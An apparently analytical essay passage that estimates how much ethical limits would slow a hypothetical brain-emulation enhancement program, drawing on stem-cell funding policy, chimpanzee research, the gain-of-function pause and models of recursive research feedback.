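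Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. A team in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, and many people objected because extracting them destroys an embryo. Under President George W. Bush's policy, federal agencies could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating new lines or studying them. Companies, private donors and state governments could still pay for either. Scientists who took both kinds of money had to keep separate laboratories for them. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older lines, so few were useful for treating patients.

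### How much American research fell

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) uses RNA interference, a method of switching off genes, as a control to estimate how the 2001 policy affected American stem cell research. That field was new and growing quickly everywhere, so comparing the number of American papers before and after 2001 would not isolate the policy's effect. RNA interference also began with an American breakthrough in 1998 and seemed about as important, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields.

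They started with 16 major papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. They treated each later paper that cited one of these as follow-on research and recorded whether its main contact author worked in the United States. They then estimated how far American stem-cell research had fallen relative to foreign research, after allowing for the corresponding change in RNA interference. For example, if the ratio of American to foreign papers fell to 40% of its earlier level in stem cells and to 80% in RNA interference, the method would put American stem-cell research at 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or half, of what it would otherwise have been.

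| Period | American follow-on research, relative to the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | 21% lower, not statistically significant |

The policy can't explain most of the drop in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and a new project usually takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues blame the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration stopped reviewing pending grant applications. The yearly estimates are also noisy. American research was already more than a third below the expected level in 1999, though that gap was barely statistically significant. The estimate for 2007 is compatible with anything from a gap of nearly half to an American lead of about 20%.

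The result also depends on the choice of control. When Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cells with animal and adult stem cells instead, the only significant American decline was 36% in 2002 and 2003. They trust this comparison less because many laboratories used both kinds of cell, so the policy probably affected the control too.

The top 25 American universities lost about a third of their expected output on average, but recovered almost completely after 2003. Other American institutions lost 46% of theirs and had only partly recovered by 2007. Money seems to explain the difference. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Foreign partners also helped. The number of papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number with only American authors fell much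 more.

### Whether the loss lasted

Later studies found less damage. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on these cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them. Their share was also 34% in RNA interference, and 29% in other stem-cell research. Vakili and colleagues conclude that the policy caused a brief lag but had no significant effect on the total.

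This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to. Scientists worldwide published only 42 of these papers in the first five years after 1998, so a large American shortfall in those years would hardly change a total that runs to 2010. The two teams also measured different things. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* (Moon and Cho, 2014) reports that others had explained such disagreements by noting that American performance looks worse in papers that cite the founding work than in papers that describe making or using the cells. *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (Löser, Schirm and colleagues, 2010) used the second measure and credited American groups with 41.1% of 989 papers published up to 2008.

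Moon and Cho looked separately at papers on creating new cell lines, the work that Bush's policy targeted most directly. The American share of these papers fell from 25% before 2002 to 13.9% in 2002–2005, while the American share of papers on turning the cells into other tissues rose from 25% to 31.6%. Scientists apparently stayed in the field but moved to the parts the government would still fund. Only 94 papers in eleven years dealt with new lines, though, and the earlier 25% could be as few as two out of eight. The American share of new-line papers over all eleven years was 24%, so it must have recovered after 2005.

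State governments paid for some of the recovery. In 2007 they provided $250 million for this research. Publications grew quickly in states that had begun funding it in 2005 or 2006 and fell in states that never did. But state money can't have started the 2004 rebound that Furman and colleagues found, because almost none had arrived by then.

Vakili and colleagues also report on ten countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, whose laws or policies restricted the research itself, not just one source of funding. These countries contributed 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of those on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference. If their share would have been similar in all three fields without the restrictions, they produced about 40% of the embryonic stem cell papers they could have. Most of the papers date from the later years, so these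 countries had not caught up as the Americans had. Cultural attitudes may explain part of the gap, and Vakili and colleagues had to judge how to classify countries that changed their rules.

### Stem cells without embryos

In the long term, biologists answered the objection about embryos with induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary adult cells reprogrammed to behave much like embryonic ones. Making them destroys no embryo. According to *Global trends in clinical trials involving pluripotent stem cells*, Takahashi and Yamanaka first reported these cells in 2006, and publications on them have multiplied since. Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues (2023), in *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells*, found that clinical studies had been switching to them from embryonic cells since 2018.

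The new cells came too late to explain the American recovery, which began two years before they were first reported. They eventually let scientists pursue many of the same treatments without the moral problem, which is what a good surrogate would do for an enhancement program. The first report of a substitute came eight years after human embryonic cells were isolated, and clinical studies took another twelve years to begin switching. Takahashi and Yamanaka worked in Japan, one of the ten restricted countries, but a single case is weak evidence that the restrictions encouraged the discovery.

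### One-time delays and lasting slowdowns

Whether a field recovers matters a great deal for the slowdown factor. If a limit costs a fixed amount of time and the work then continues at full speed,

factor = 1 + delay ÷ time without the limit

so the factor gets closer to 1 as the project gets longer. If the limit permanently reduces the speed of the work,

factor = 1 ÷ share of the speed that remains

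and the factor is the same for a project of any length.

Furman and colleagues' yearly estimates add up to about 4.2 years' worth of expected American research in the seven years from 2001 to 2007, which is a delay of 2.8 years. This assumes that the expected amount was the same every year. The table compares a full recovery after 2007 with a permanent loss of 29%, the average loss for 2004–2007. It uses papers as a measure of progress, and its figures are for a project that begins when the limits do.

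| Time without limits | Time if output recovers after seven years | Time if output stays 29% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.0 years (factor 2.0) | 2.8 years (factor 1.4) |
| 10 years | 12.8 years (factor 1.3) | 14.1 years (factor 1.4) |
| 20 years | 22.8 years (factor 1.1) | 28.1 years (factor 1.4) |

The same calculation for the ten restricted countries gives a lasting factor of roughly 2.3 to 2.5.

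Ethical limits would cause both kinds of delay in an enhancement program. Building a surrogate, training monitors and arranging storage would mostly delay the start, while a cap on variants or a review in every round would slow the work throughout. The start-up delays would therefore matter more in a short program, and the continuing limits more in a long one.

Research doesn't always recover after a limit is lifted. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, restricted work with fetal tissue in 2019 and removed the restrictions in 2021. HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) reports that the agency spent $115 million on such projects in 2018 and $53 million in 2024. Scientists may have been afraid to start projects that the next government could stop, and the agency did stop funding them in January 2026. But they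 may also have found better methods, and spending is a poor measure of results.

### Hepatitis C vaccines without chimpanzees

The stem-cell limit restricted the material scientists wanted to study, whereas the end of American government funding for invasive chimpanzee research removed a stand-in for humans. Chimpanzees are the only animals besides humans that hepatitis C infects naturally, and scientists first cloned the virus's genome from an infected chimpanzee. *Hepatitis C virus infection and related liver disease*, a 2013 review, describes them as the only animals in which researchers could extensively test whether a vaccine worked. The NIH stopped awarding new grants for chimpanzee research in 2011 and later decided to end its support for invasive studies.

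Chimpanzees were an imperfect substitute for humans. They get a milder disease, and their infections seem to become chronic less often, although reviews disagree on how often. *Animal Models to Study Hepatitis C Virus Infection* gives a rate of 30 to 40%, compared with about 85% in humans, while *Modeling HCV disease in animals* gives about 60%. Chimpanzees were also scarce and expensive, so research on them would have been slow even if nobody had objected. The main alternative is to infect small monkeys such as marmosets with a related virus, GBV-B. This lets researchers study a similar infection, but not test a hepatitis C vaccine directly.

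There is still no vaccine, but that is weak evidence of how much the funding decision slowed the work. Hartlage and Kapoor (2021), in *Hepatitis C Virus Vaccine Research*, report that the first vaccine to reach a phase II trial, which tests whether a treatment works in people, failed to prevent chronic infection despite promising preclinical results. More chimpanzee studies might have revealed the problem or produced the same false confidence. New drugs also cure most infections, which makes a vaccine less urgent. The reviews show what researchers lost, but none measures the loss in months or failed vaccines, so we can't calculate a slowdown factor from this case.

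It does show that a rule protecting one kind of subject can move the risk to another, a side effect that a program under strict limits should expect. Hartlage and Kapoor describe discussions, prompted partly by the lack of animal models, about deliberately infecting human volunteers. The new drugs make this much safer than it used to be. If concern for emulated mice ended their use before a better surrogate existed, a person would be the first subject of a new edit.

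### The pause on virus experiments

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. It let some projects resume early, then replaced the pause in December 2017 with a review of each risky proposal.

A project that stopped on the first day of the pause and restarted on the last lost a little over three years. If it needed five years of work, its slowdown factor was about 1.6. Projects with exemptions lost less time, and any that never restarted were never finished. For some questions, researchers could use weakened viruses or isolated viral proteins, but these can't show whether a complete, altered virus would spread between animals.

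We know from the dates how long the restriction lasted, but not how much research it prevented. Measuring that would require a comparison like the one for stem cells, which two events make difficult. Influenza researchers had already agreed to stop some of these experiments for about a year in 2012, so the period before the pause is not a normal baseline. Covid-19 then transformed virus research in 2020, only two years after the pause ended. The factor of 1.6 is therefore only a calculation for one hypothetical project and deserves much less weight than the stem-cell estimates.

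### How far the cases apply to emulations

American stem-cell research recovered largely because scientists found ways around the limit. The policy covered only federal money, so they took money from donors and states, or worked with partners in countries with looser rules. A constrained enhancement program, by definition, obeys its limits whoever pays and wherever the work is done. The American recovery is therefore better evidence that scientists can get around a limited funding rule than that careful methods can replace the forbidden ones.

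The ten restricted countries are a closer match, because their rules applied to the research itself. But their scientists could still switch to other stem cells or read what unrestricted laboratories abroad had published. An enhancement program might have no unrestricted laboratories to learn from. It would, however, have tools that stem-cell laboratories lacked, such as identical controls and spare hardware to run its subjects faster.

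Induced pluripotent stem cells are the one clear case of a substitute that removed the moral objection and also came to be used in much of the research. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and people remember successful substitutes more easily than fields that waited for one that never came.

None of these cases shows how much losing mass search would slow research, because the researchers could never copy their subjects by the thousand. At its worst, the 2001 policy roughly halved American follow-on research, while the moderate limits in the running example cut the number of variants from 1,000 to ten.

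Paper counts also don't measure how much progress was lost. Halving the number of variants from 1,000 to 500 reduces a program's gain per round by only about 6% if effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, but almost doubles the wait for a rare edit. A 50% fall in publications could therefore mean a trivial delay in treatments or a very long one. The stem-cell studies didn't measure treatments, so they don't show which it was.

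## Combining the parts into a range

The slowdown factor is the ratio of rounds multiplied by the ratio of round lengths. In the running example, 15 days of review lengthen each round from 50 days to 65, so the ratio of round lengths is 1.3 for every constrained program. The ratio of rounds depends on how many variants the limits allow and how common useful edits are.

For edits whose effects are small and follow a bell curve, the table shows the time needed to reach the gain that the unrestricted program makes in ten rounds. For rare edits, it shows the time needed to find one that works. The moderate limits allow ten variants per round.

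| Limits and edits | Ratio of rounds | Slowdown factor | Time without limits | Time with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Moderate, small effects centred on zero | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Moderate, average edit harmful by one spread | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Moderate, average edit harmful by two spreads | 15 | 20 | 1.4 years | 27 years |
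| Moderate, one edit in 5,000 works | 91 | 118 | 9 months | 89 years |
| Same, and both programs have a 20-fold screen | 25 | 32 | 7 weeks | 4.5 years |
| Same, but only the constrained program has the screen | 4.6 | 6 | 9 months | 4.5 years |
| Strict, and nobody can validate a surrogate | No upper bound | No upper bound | As above | Never |

The fair figure for a screened search is 32, not 6, because the unrestricted program may use the screen too. The screen still saves the constrained program more than 80 years and the unrestricted program only about seven months.

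Careful methods also change the other figures. If both programs use a model to choose their edits, the constrained program needs about 84 rounds instead of 500. The unrestricted program still picks its first 1,000 edits blindly and needs about 2.2 rounds instead of 5.5, so the factor of 118 falls to about 50. If single tests are as noisy as IQ scores, the factor of 2.7 for small effects rises above 7, but testing everyone 49 times lowers it to about 3. If researchers could safely combine the ten best edits from a large round, the factor would be about 8.5.

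Strict limits forbid any edit without prior evidence of benefit. If a good surrogate already exists, they slow research little more than the moderate limits do. The slowdown factor is then about 32 for rare edits and 2 for small effects centred on zero. If no surrogate or other source can supply that evidence, the program may never try an edit, so it never finishes.

Building the surrogate also takes time, say five years. The unrestricted program doesn't wait for it and finds its rare edit in nine months without a screen. The strict program needs five years for the surrogate and another four and a half for its rounds, so the factor is about 13. That is lower than 32, even though the strict program now takes twice as long, because the unrestricted program no longer has the screen.

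### When both programs run faster

The table assumes that everyone runs at ten times human speed, which leaves most of the constrained program's hardware idle. At 100 times human speed, its rounds take 38 days including review. Against the unrestricted program's 50-day rounds, the factor for small effects falls from 2.7 to

2.1 × 38 ÷ 50 = 1.6

But the unrestricted program can run faster too. If it switches from 1,000 variants to 100 at the same higher speed, its rounds take 23 days. It then gains only 1.6 times as much per round as the constrained program, but it finishes rounds 1.65 times as fast, so the factor is again 2.7. The higher speed still helps the constrained program, which gets the same gain in 2.2 years instead of 3.7, but it doesn't reduce the factor.

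Speed narrows the gap more when useful edits are rare. It cuts the constrained program's time from 89 years to 52, and the factor falls from 118 to 69. The unrestricted program can't speed up in the same way, because it needs its large number of variants. It does best by running more of them more slowly. With 2,500 variants at four times human speed, it finds the edit in about 241 days instead of 276, which raises the factor to 79.

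### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, and everyone again runs at ten times human speed. The factors in each pair are listed in the same order as the values tried.

| Input | Assumed value | Values tried | Factor, small effects | Factor, rare edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on variants | 10 | 100 and 5 | 1.7 and 3.6 | 12 and 236 |
| Average harm of an edit | None | None and two spreads | 2.7 and 20 | Not applicable |
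| Share of edits that work | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 and 1 in 50,000 | Not applicable | 7 and 129 |
| Review per round | 15 days | 1.5 and 120 days | 2.2 and 7.2 | 93 and 308 |
| Test length | 300 subjective days | Three years and 30 days | 2.4 and 3.5 | 101 and 150 |

Moving from the small-effects column to the rare-edits column multiplies the factor by 43, more than any change within a column. For rare edits, the cap and the share of edits that work matter about equally. For small effects, the average harm of an edit matters most, followed by review time, and even a cap of five variants only raises the factor to 3.6. The ranking depends partly on the values chosen. For example, review time would rank higher if a committee took two years over each round.

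Test length has the least effect on the factor but a large effect on how long people wait. Three-year tests lower the factor for rare edits from 118 to 101, because 15 days of review are a smaller share of a longer round, but they lengthen the constrained search from 89 years to 198.

Changing one input at a time hides how the inputs interact. Raising the cap to 100 cuts the factor for rare edits to 12, and assuming one edit in 50 works cuts it to 7. If the two reductions multiplied, both changes together would give about 0.7, which is impossible for a well-run unrestricted program. The combined figure is 1.5, because a program has little use for extra variants once useful edits are common.

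A fuller method draws all the inputs at random many times and calculates how much of the variation in the result would disappear if researchers learned the true value of one input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does this for a different question, whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating it. Learning how quickly software efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%, so the remaining 31% comes from how that one input combines with the rest. Nobody could do this properly for emulations yet, because it needs a believable range for each input, and for the share of edits that work, one in 50 and one in 50,000 both seem possible.

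### When enhanced emulations do the research

The analysis so far assumes that the researchers stay the same while their subjects improve. If enhanced emulations joined the research team, each improvement would help the team find the next one.

Shulman described this feedback in 2008 in Overcoming Bias' *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a guest post on Hanson's blog. He starts from the moment when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human one costs to hire. From then on, the supply of experts no longer limits the project, but its hardware does. His model has three quantities. Knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations. Hardware, h, is fixed in the short run. Efficiency, e, is how many researchers one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on knowledge. Knowledge then grows at the rate

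ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman points out that steady doubling requires e to be "a very specific function of s", and a different one for each amount of hardware. To double every six months, efficiency has to rise in exact proportion to knowledge, with the right constant for the hardware. He expects improvement to become very slow with much less hardware and to explode immediately with ten times as much.

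In the equation, hardware (h) multiplies the whole right-hand side, so changing it speeds up or slows down growth without altering the shape of the curve. Ten times the hardware would shorten a six-month doubling time to 18 days, and a tenth of the hardware would lengthen it to five years, but the doubling time would stay constant in either case. Whether growth accelerates or dies away depends on how efficiency responds to knowledge.

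Ethical limits that slow all the work by the same factor act like a cut in hardware. If the unrestricted program's efficiency doubles every six months, it doubles four times in two years, a 16-fold gain. A program 2.7 times slower doubles about one and a half times, a 2.8-fold gain. The slower program takes 5.4 years to reach 16-fold, which is still 2.7 times as long, but the unrestricted program is nearly six times as efficient as the slower one after two years and 33 times as efficient after four. People who mainly want a better memory will care about the 5.4-year wait, while governments or firms worried about a rival will probably care more about the size of the lead.

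How large the lead can get depends on the relationship between knowledge and efficiency:

| Efficiency rises with | Growth of the unrestricted program | Its lead in efficiency over a program 2.7 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of knowledge | Slows down | Never more than 2.7-fold |
| Knowledge itself | Doubles steadily | Grows without limit |
| The square of knowledge | Speeds up until the equation gives infinity at a finite date | Infinite at that date, when the slower program has gained 2.5-fold |

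No real program would become infinitely efficient. The last row means only that the equation stops being a useful description before that date.

Yudkowsky describes the same three possibilities with the number k from nuclear physics, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next step of a chain reaction. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. The example shows how much a short delay can slow a feedback loop, though Yudkowsky stresses that he isn't arguing that minds behave like uranium.

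Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds such a wait into a model of AI research. His reproduction number, R, compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. More researchers or hardware make this happen faster, but only up to a limiting growth rate of

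ln R ÷ τ

where τ is the time before an improvement comes back as better research. If R were 2 and τ were one round, research capability could at most double each round. A program with 50-day rounds would improve about 158-fold in a year, and one with 65-day rounds about 49-fold. Fifteen days of review look minor in a single round and much less so after a year of compounding.

Limits could also lower R itself. In Burtsev's model, a rule that only slows the work leaves R unchanged, but a rule that keeps some improvements from reaching the researchers reduces it. Suppose R is 1.5 without limits, and the edits that reviewers allow researchers to adopt provide only 60% of the benefit. R falls to 0.9, and the feedback fades instead of growing. The gap between the programs with and without limits would then widen with the size of the improvement they were aiming for, so no single slowdown factor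 would describe it.

Burtsev also identifies two things that could narrow the gap. The first is that progress usually gets harder as the good ideas run out, which can push R back below 1 and end a runaway. The constrained program could then catch up while its rival barely advanced. The second is sharing results. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.8 on its own and passes on improvements worth another 0.3 to the other, their combined R is 1.1. Several small programs that published everything might therefore sustain a feedback that none of them could alone.

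Hanson doubted that the feedback would favour whoever started it. In an exchange that he and Yudkowsky reprint, he says that a firm that is good at making emulations need not be good at making cheaper ones, and that anyone with money can invest in research. Yudkowsky answers that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research. Hanson replies that the true cost of using your own emulation is the rent you could have charged for it. He is right about the accounting, but his argument depends on a rental market. If firms rent out their enhanced researchers, a slower program can hire them. Shulman expects the leader to keep its design secret, which would leave a slower program with no enhanced researchers to hire.

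### Whether faster researchers would be enough

Enhanced researchers would speed up design and analysis, but committee meetings would take as long as before. If the researchers cut design from 20 days to two, a round falls to 32 days in the unrestricted program and 47 in the constrained one. The factor for small effects then rises from 2.7 to 3.1. At 100 times human speed, with 100 variants against ten, the rounds take 5 and 20 days and the factor is about 6.5. This feedback therefore increases the proportional delay from slow review, unless the reviewers speed up too.

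The need for experiments could slow both programs. The same worry comes up in debates about AI that improves AI, because testing new ideas for training a model takes large amounts of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could bring runaway progress.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing if the elasticity is above 1, but achieve almost nothing without more experiments if it is near 0.

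Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on what counts as an experiment. When they used the total amount of research computing, the elasticity was 2.58. When they used the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, runaway progress would require ideas to get easier to find as research advanced, which they consider fairly implausible. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every firm always spent a third as much computing on research as on training. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it keeps the number of large experiments constant.

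Two models from 2026 approach the question differently. Tadepalli holds human researchers and computing fixed and finds two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration. AI has to be quick enough both at taking over research tasks and at getting more work out of each unit of computing. Each condition is expressed as a ratio that must be above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both have wide ranges that include values below 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of the random draws, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model counts the computing that runs automated researchers but not the computing that experiments need, so its results don't resolve the objection.

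*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does allow for experiments. It multiplies three quantities: how much research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI, and how much better AI improves research. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the product to reach 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many AI tests, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% for each of the 16 points the company's models had gained. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. On these figures the product is about 0.6, but they add that the effect seems to be getting stronger, so the product might still reach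 1.

The two models conflict less than they seem to, because Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback has been so far, while Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would sustain it if they continued. The question Whitfill and Wu left open matters more for an enhancement program, because its experiments are tests on people, which a cap limits directly.

A cap written as a fixed number of people gets relatively stricter as the software improves. Suppose researchers can't replace experiments and the software becomes 16 times as efficient. The unrestricted program could then run 16,000 variants on the hardware that used to run 1,000, while the capped program would still run ten. The factor would rise from 2.7 to about 3.3 for small effects, and from 118 to about 620 for rare edits.

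The gap could shrink instead if better researchers can replace experiments. Enhanced neuroscientists who could predict which edits were worth trying might raise the share that work from one in 5,000 to one in 50. The factor for rare edits would then be about 7, even with the cap still at ten.
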